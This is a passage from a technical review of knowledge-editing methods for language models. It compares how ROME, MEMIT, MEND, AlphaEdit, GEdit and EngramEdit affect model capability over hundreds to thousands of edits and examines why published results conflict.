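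For ROME, Li and colleagues required the model to write its answers, so their scores of zero could in principle mean only that it had lost the answer format. But the model that Yang and colleagues edited with ROME also kept 93% of its score on Natural Questions, where it had to write answers, and its perplexity was 37.5, almost exactly what it was before editing. A model that predicts ordinary text as well as before is very unlikely to have lost all ability to answer questions, so the two edited models must themselves have been different.

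The choice of edits could account for some of this difference. Yang and colleagues removed every edit known to cause collapse on its own, and Li and colleagues report no such filter. But only 21 of the 21,919 CounterFact edits collapse Llama 2, so a random 100 would include at least one of them about 9% of the time. The score also fell to 27.0% after 50 edits and then to 0.1% after 100, which looks more like accumulating damage than a single edit causing collapse.

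The ranking of the editors also suggests that the list of facts doesn't fully explain the different results. MEMIT did much better than ROME in Li and colleagues' experiment but much worse in Yang and colleagues'. A list that was simply harder should have hurt both editors. A list could be hard for ROME in particular, but differences in the software or its settings seem more likely.

All three groups used EasyEdit, an open-source collection of editing methods, but their code may still have differed. The key mismatch that Gupta and colleagues corrected in ROME's code affects Llama 2 only if no special token comes before the text, so a change in how the program tokenizes prompts could change the results. The layer that ROME edits and the numerical precision could also affect them. The most direct test would be to run the same 100 edits, in the same order, through both groups' programs, which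 would rule out the edits as the cause if the results still differed.

The evidence on MEND is less balanced. Gupta and colleagues found that its edit success dropped before 100 edits in all four of their samples. Their results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J agree with those of Yang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues for Llama 2. Li and colleagues list MEND in one place among the editors that degrade performance and in another among those that preserve it.

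One possible explanation is that MEND's edits did not accumulate in Li and colleagues' run. If the program restored the original weights after each edit, or barely changed them, the model would look intact after any number of edits. Their MMLU scores for MEND on Llama 2 are consistent with this, staying within 0.15 points of each other from 1 edit to 1,000. Li and colleagues measured general abilities rather than edit success, so their scores cannot show whether MEND wrote the new facts harmlessly or failed to write them. Testing whether the model still gives the new answers after 1,000 edits would distinguish the two.

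The same caution applies to PMET's count of 1,000 or more on Llama 2. PMET reduced Mistral to zero within 20 edits and GPT-2 XL within 50. After 500 PMET edits, Llama 2 still scored 45.6% on MMLU, but its TruthfulQA score was 23.50%, identical to that of Llama 2 models that KN had ruined. Either the MMLU or the TruthfulQA score reported for PMET may belong to a different model.

### Are larger models more robust?

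Li and colleagues concluded that larger models suffer fewer side effects, while Ma and colleagues concluded that they suffer more. The evidence for both claims is weak.

Li and colleagues compared six Pythia models, which share a design and training data and range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of size, but none of the models could do the tasks even before editing. They scored between 24.4% and 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and below 5% on GSM8K.

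After 10 ROME edits, the MMLU scores were:

| Pythia model | Unedited, % | After 10 ROME edits, % |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| 410M | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| 1B | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 2.8B | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| 6.9B | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| 12B | 26.2 | 2.6 |

The two middle models did best, and the two largest had almost stopped giving readable answers. By 50 edits, all six models scored at or near zero. The scores mainly show how many edits each model could take and still produce a letter, and this number did not rise steadily with model size. With MEMIT, all the models kept their near-chance scores for 100 edits, but the twelve scores for the 2.8B and 6.9B models are identical, so one of the two sets must be a copy.

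Ma and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL's scores were largely unchanged, while both Llama models scored close to zero. Gupta and colleagues also found that GPT-2 XL tolerated more MEMIT edits than GPT-J, which is four times as large. Li and colleagues found that 1,000 MEMIT edits left GPT-2 XL's MMLU score unchanged but halved its BBH score. The MMLU score was already at chance before editing.

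GPT-2 XL seems to tolerate more MEMIT edits than these larger models, but its smaller size may not be the reason. The models also differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer, and MEMIT edits different layers in each. An editor may also do less harm because it changes less. For example, MEMIT wrote only 23 of the 107 hard cases into GPT-2 XL.

A more capable model can also lose more points because it starts with a higher score. In Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction of AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B had the highest initial score on XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. After about 5,000 edits, its score dropped to the level of the weaker models, whose scores had changed little since an early drop. It therefore lost the most points, even though it ended no worse than the others. A fair test of the effect of model size would use models from one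 family that all start well above chance, and would report edit success alongside retention.

### The edits matter as much as their number

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the list of edits matters. They ran the same editors on the same models with two lists of 107 edits. The table shows Llama 2's perplexity after editing, compared with 37.25 before.

| Editor | Ordinary edits | HardCF edits |
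|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.5 | 1.19 × 10¹¹ |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 |

For ROME and MEMIT, the outcome depended almost entirely on which list of facts was edited. Constrained fine-tuning and MEND ruined the model with either list. A model can therefore tolerate many ordinary edits but very few hard ones from the same editor, so a single count for "ROME on Llama 2" is incomplete unless it specifies which facts were edited.

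The type of knowledge being edited matters too. Ma and colleagues found that after 100 edits with ROME, Llama 2's scores on the same tasks were relatively high when the edits were to facts, but very low when they were to definitions of concepts.

Few edits in CounterFact are fatal on their own. With ROME's original code and edits applied in random order, the median run would make about 200 edits to GPT-2 XL before reaching a fatal one.

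Yang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 new edits about widely known subjects with single-word names, such as Tesla, Minecraft and France. When each edit was applied separately to GPT-2 XL with ROME, 469 of them, about a third, raised perplexity above 1,000. At that rate, more than half of editing runs would collapse by the second edit. The corrected code should prevent most of these failures. But they looked rare on CounterFact, and well-known companies, products and countries are among the subjects whose facts people are most likely to want to update.

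## Do newer editors keep models intact over thousands of edits?

ROME and MEMIT often damage a model within a few hundred edits. The developers of several newer editors report that general capability is almost unchanged after 3,000, 5,000 or even 10,000 edits. Most of the evidence on these editors comes from their developers. Other researchers have tested AlphaEdit, with conflicting results. One study found stable performance up to 3,000 edits, while another found that a model scored no better than chance on MMLU after 1,000.

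### How the newer editors limit damage

AlphaEdit's projection leaves updates free to act along directions with eigenvalues below 0.01, which is small but not zero. If the matrix behind those eigenvalues is an average over the sampled keys, a projected update Δ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta k\rVert^2 \le 0.01\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2$$

The left side is the average squared change in the layer's output for a sampled key k, and ‖Δ‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of the update. The same bound holds for the sum of all updates so far. If the norm of that combined update grows tenfold, the bound allows a hundred times as much average squared change, so the protection can weaken over thousands of edits even for facts in the sample.

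The free directions can also become crowded. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, calculated how much of a wanted change AlphaEdit actually writes. For a single edit with key k, the share is ρ/(1 + ρ), where

$$\rho = (Pk)^{\top}\left(I + PK_pK_p^{\top}P\right)^{-1}Pk$$

P is the projection and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. With no earlier edits, ρ is the squared length of the part of k that lies in the free directions. If ρ is 9, AlphaEdit writes 90% of the change. If one earlier edit had the same key, ρ drops to 0.9 and AlphaEdit writes 47% of the change. The editor MetaKE estimates this shortfall while choosing the target value and adjusts the target accordingly.

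*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GEdit, which also uses a projection but chooses the protected directions differently. It blocks every change along the directions that account for most of the variation in ordinary keys. With a threshold of 90%, this protects 9,104 of the 14,336 directions in a layer of Llama 3 8B. GEdit also adjusts its penalty for each edit so that it writes a fixed share of every wanted change. PRUNE and RECT, by contrast, limit the size of an update without checking which facts it disturbs.

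EngramEdit edits a separate memory, a table that maps sequences of two to four tokens to learned vectors, and leaves the transformer's own weights unchanged. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, the model that Cai and colleagues edited, this memory holds 31.4 billion of the 68.5 billion parameters. To change a fact about a person, the editor adds corrections to the vectors for sequences that end with the person's name. It penalizes large corrections to short or common sequences, which are more likely to occur in unrelated text. The model processes a passage exactly as before if the passage contains none of the edited sequences. This guarantee is stronger than AlphaEdit's, but it is only available for models built with such a memory.

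### The reported results

| Editor | Base model | Edits (facts per update) | Probe and sample size | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 3,000 (100) | Six-task battery, F1 | Original performance kept on all six | Fang and colleagues, its developers |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B and others | Up to 10,000 (100) | Edit tests, the six tasks, BoolQ, HellaSwag, XSTest | Stable to 3,000, decline after about 5,000 | Suresh and Hariharan, independent |
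| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2,000 (1) | SST-2, 200 items | 96.5% to 50.5% | Liu and colleagues, developers of a rival |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 5,000 (1) | SST-2, 200 items | 77.0% to 76.0% | Liu and colleagues, developers of a rival |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 (varied) | MMLU, probably 400 questions | 62.8% to between 22.8% and 57.5% over five runs | Anand, independent |
| GEdit | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 10,000 (probably 1) | SST-2 and MMLU, 200 items each | SST-2 from 96.5% to no lower than 92%; MMLU F1 from 62% to 58% | Liu and colleagues, its developers |
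| EngramEdit | LongCat-Flash-Lite | 5,000 (100) | Six-task battery, 100 items each | Over 96% of mean F1 kept | Cai and colleagues, its developers |
| ManiEdit | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 500 long passages | MMLU | 70.4% to 64.9% | Its developers |

Fang and colleagues report a batch size of 100 for their main experiment with 2,000 edits, and they most likely used the same size for the capability test.

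### AlphaEdit under its original conditions

In the original test, Fang and colleagues found that Llama 3's scores on all six tasks stayed at their pre-edit level through 3,000 edits. They concluded that the projection protects general capability as well as the sampled facts.

Suresh and Hariharan repeated the editing experiment with the official code, changing it only to resolve software dependencies. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, they measured 99.3% edit success and 93.4% generalization, close to the original 98.9% and 94.2%. They then continued to 10,000 edits, testing after every 1,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Their results agree with the original paper over the range both cover, and the original test stopped before the decline began.

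Even within that range, the claim that editing leaves preserved knowledge unaffected is too strong. Locality on CounterFact measures how often a model prefers the right object for neighbouring subjects. In the original paper, Llama 3's locality fell from 89.5% to 67.9% after 2,000 edits, and the reproduction found 69.0%. Guessing gives about 50%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The new answers may have spread to similar subjects without causing general damage. The six tasks rarely involve facts about those subjects, so their stable scores don't contradict the loss.

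### Edits against weight updates

AlphaEdit's original test made 3,000 edits in only 30 weight updates. When Liu and colleagues used a separate update for each fact, Llama 3 performed at chance on SST-2 after 2,000 CounterFact edits. When they wrote 200 facts per update, AlphaEdit made 10,000 edits without causing the model to collapse, although its accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by about half.

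It is not obvious why the number of updates should matter so much. If the keys and target values of all the facts were fixed in advance and the arithmetic were exact, AlphaEdit would reach the same final weights in any one layer whether it wrote 100 facts together or one at a time. Its penalty for disturbing earlier edits makes the formula equivalent to recursive least squares, a standard method for updating a regression as new data arrive without refitting it from the start.

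The editor finds each target value by running the current model. With one fact per update, all the earlier edits have already changed that model, so an error in one update can affect the next. With 100 facts per update, the editor computes all 100 targets from the same model before changing anything.

Rounding may add to the problem. Liu and colleagues loaded their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight's value. The rounded update no longer lies entirely in AlphaEdit's free directions, so the projection protects less than the theory implies. GEdit's scores held steady in the same format, so rounding is unlikely to be the whole cause. Repeating the AlphaEdit run in 32-bit precision would show how much rounding contributes.

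Larger batches do not always help. When Liu and colleagues wrote 10,000 ZsRE facts into GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer for 64.3% of them with one fact per update, 55.2% with 20 and 35.4% with 200. Accuracy on unrelated questions also fell, from 18.7% with one fact per update to 14.3% with 200. A report on any of these editors therefore needs to give both the number of edits and the number of updates.

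### Base models, datasets and borrowed settings

Some models survived thousands of one-fact updates, so batch size alone does not explain the conflict. After 5,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, GPT-J had lost only one point on SST-2. Llama 3 scored 90.5% after 5,000 ZsRE edits but fell to chance after 2,000 CounterFact edits. CounterFact's new objects are improbable, so writing them may require larger changes to the model. GPT-2 XL also lost almost nothing, but it started at 62.5%, close enough to chance (50%) that the test could show little loss.

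Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families, including Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. They attribute this to assumptions about model structure built into AlphaEdit and similar methods. Phi-3, for example, fuses feed-forward matrices that the models in the original study keep separate. On Llama 3.2 1B, which is closer to the original models, 91.7% of 2,000 edits succeeded, but locality fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

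Anand's experiment used AlphaEdit, which belongs to one of these newer families, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the best two of the five runs, the model kept 86% and 71% of its original MMLU score, after correction for guessing. In the other three, it kept almost none. Collapse is therefore a serious risk for this editor on this model, but not inevitable after 1,000 edits.

Anand took the settings for MEMIT and AlphaEdit unchanged from EasyEdit. This fairly tests what a user gets by running the software as downloaded, but it doesn't show what AlphaEdit could do with settings tuned for Qwen. Liu and colleagues give two examples of how much settings matter. In the first, they tested a version of MEMIT with AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits, known as HSE. On Llama 3, it failed completely over 10,000 CounterFact edits with a penalty of 20,000 or less, but gave usable results at 50,000. In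 the second, they replaced AlphaEdit's protected directions with GEdit's, which raised the share of edits that Llama 3 answered correctly after 10,000 one-fact updates from 0% to 77.8%.

The second result suggests that the problem on Llama 3 is AlphaEdit's rule for choosing directions, not projection itself. But the test measured edit success, so it doesn't show that general capability also recovered. The result also comes from GEdit's developers, who had more reason to tune their own editor than AlphaEdit. The same concern applies to AlphaEdit's original paper, in which RECT and PRUNE did badly, and to the ManiEdit paper, in which RECT scored below chance on MMLU.

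Anand's smaller text sample, 20,000 instead of 100,000, may have hurt AlphaEdit, depending on how the software calculates the key statistics. If the software averages over the keys, a smaller sample makes the eigenvalues noisier but leaves their typical size unchanged. If it sums over them, a fifth of the data gives eigenvalues about a fifth as large, so more directions fall below the 0.01 cutoff. AlphaEdit would then treat some directions as free when it should have protected them.

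With averaging, 20,000 samples are probably enough for most directions. Liu and colleagues got about 40 million keys from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, so 20,000 samples would give about 8 million, or more than 500 for each dimension of a Llama 3 layer. Anand argues that the comparison between MEMIT and AlphaEdit is unaffected because both used the same statistics. But a smaller sample may affect the two methods differently, since MEMIT uses the statistics to set a gradual penalty and AlphaEdit uses them for a sharp cutoff. Repeating the run with 100,000 samples would show whether the sample size affected the comparison.

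### Collapsed models that pass the edit tests

AlphaEdit was not the only editor to fail in Anand's study. Three of five pairings of model and editor scored at the level of guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits:

| Editor | MMLU on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU on Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | Not run, no published settings |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 24.25% |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00% | 21.25% |

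The count of five includes aggressive LoRA, which Anand had removed from the main results, but appears to leave out the gentle LoRA setting, which Anand ran on both models. MEMIT's results are the most informative. MEMIT left one seven-billion-parameter model nearly intact and ruined another, so an editor's good result on one model is weak evidence about how it will affect other models.

Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout these runs, and locality looked normal. Guessing between the old and new objects would have given an edit success of about 0.5, so the editors had stored the new facts, but they had also destroyed the models' ability to answer exam questions.

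Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on a different model with a stricter test, in which the right answer must be the model's most probable output. These are their results for Llama 3 after 5,000 CounterFact edits, one fact per update, in per cent:

| Editor | SST-2 (guessing gives 50) | Edit success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 96.5 | 0.3 | 21.6 |
| HSE (MEMIT with protection for earlier edits) | 54.0 | 87.1 | 14.4 |
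| AlphaEdit | 50.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GEdit | 94.0 | 96.4 | 15.0 |

Any edit test would have revealed AlphaEdit's collapse. With HSE, most edits succeeded and locality was within a point of GEdit's, but the model could barely distinguish good reviews from bad ones. A researcher who looked only at the last two columns would have rated HSE somewhat weaker than GEdit.

The HSE result also raises a doubt about why AlphaEdit outperformed MEMIT in the original paper. There, MEMIT made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in 20 updates, and its edit success on the two-candidate test was only 65.7%. In the GEdit study, HSE made the same number of edits in 2,000 updates, with 99.0% edit success. It scored 94.5% on SST-2, compared with 50.5% for AlphaEdit. Fang and colleagues include a term for earlier edits in MEMIT's formula, but the gap in edit success between MEMIT and HSE suggests that their MEMIT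 runs may have left it out. If so, some of AlphaEdit's advantage came from protecting earlier edits, which MEMIT can do without any projection.

Liu and colleagues report that scores on SST-2 and MMLU collapsed over the full 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit and the other older editors they plotted. On Llama 3, SST-2 fell to 50% and MMLU to 10%. The MMLU score can fall below the level expected from random guessing because it is a macro F1, which averages the F1 of the four answer letters equally. If each letter is correct equally often, a model that always answers A has an F1 of 0.4 for A and 0 for the others, which averages to 0.1. Both scores therefore fit a model that gives the same answer to every question. GEdit's MMLU score fell by four points, which could be chance with 200 questions, but the data would also fit a true loss of eight points.

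### What EngramEdit's average hides

Cai and colleagues summarize EngramEdit's effect on general capability with the mean F1 over six tasks. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its original mean. If that mean was 75, the score on one task could have fallen by 18 points without bringing the mean below 96% of its original value, provided the other five scores stayed the same.

The actual losses also varied by task. Scores on SST-2 and CoLA did not change, scores on RTE, NLI and MMLU stayed within four points of the originals, and the score on MRPC, which tests paraphrase detection, fell by more. Cai and colleagues suggest that paraphrase detection is more sensitive because the two sentences contain different token sequences. An edit can change how the model represents one sentence but not the other, which can change whether it judges them to match. For someone who needs a model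 to find duplicate questions, the MRPC score matters more than the average.

In the same experiment, ordinary fine-tuning and UnKE (an editor for longer texts) produced large gains on SST-2 and large losses on NLI, which partly cancel out when averaged.

Much of EngramEdit's protection probably comes from confining edits to the separate memory. Cai and colleagues also tried plain fine-tuning of the memory vectors for sequences at the end of the subject's name, without EngramEdit's penalty on common sequences. This preserved most of the mean F1 too, and MRPC again changed the most. EngramEdit's main advantage over this simpler method was better generalization (97.0% against 59.1% on CounterFact). The study did not include AlphaEdit, whose published update rule applies to a different type of feed-forward layer, so it doesn't show which of the two editors does less harm.

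### Longer answers and reasoning

Most of the capability scores above come from choosing a label or picking an option. AlphaEdit's fluency scores cover longer text, but the original and the reproduction disagree:

| Model | Original paper, before and after 2,000 edits | Reproduction, before and after 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 635.2, 622.5 | 568.7, 569.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 626.6, 597.9 | 526.5, 547.0 |

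Suresh and Hariharan could not resolve discrepancies in the generated-text scores using the released code. Editing cannot be the main cause, because the unedited models also scored much lower in the reproduction. Shorter generated texts would explain the lower scores, since text length limits this kind of entropy. In both studies, the scores after editing are far above the 437.4 that Fang and colleagues report for Llama 3 after MEMIT edits, so AlphaEdit had not left the models repeating short stretches of text.

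There is less evidence on multi-step reasoning. AlphaEdit did little harm to GSM8K performance in Chen and colleagues' medical study, but it was tested on only 100 edits. Cai and colleagues tested reasoning with MQuAKE, a set of questions that combine several edited facts. In one case, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state. The model must then name the head of state of Santos's country of citizenship.

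They edited the facts for 3,000 such cases. The model edited with EngramEdit got 9.5% of the two-step questions right when it answered directly and 36.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Writing "United Kingdom" as an intermediate step brings the edited sequences into the text, which helps the model retrieve the next fact. With written reasoning, accuracy was 20.1% on three-step questions and 15.1% on four-step ones.

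With MoEEdit, which edits the feed-forward weights of the same model, accuracy on two-step questions instead fell from 3.0% with direct answers to 0.6% with written reasoning. The model may have lost some of its ability to write a chain of steps, or it may have reasoned normally from the old facts. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using MQuAKE because every question depends on an edit. They could do so by running GSM8K on the same model before editing and after each thousand edits.
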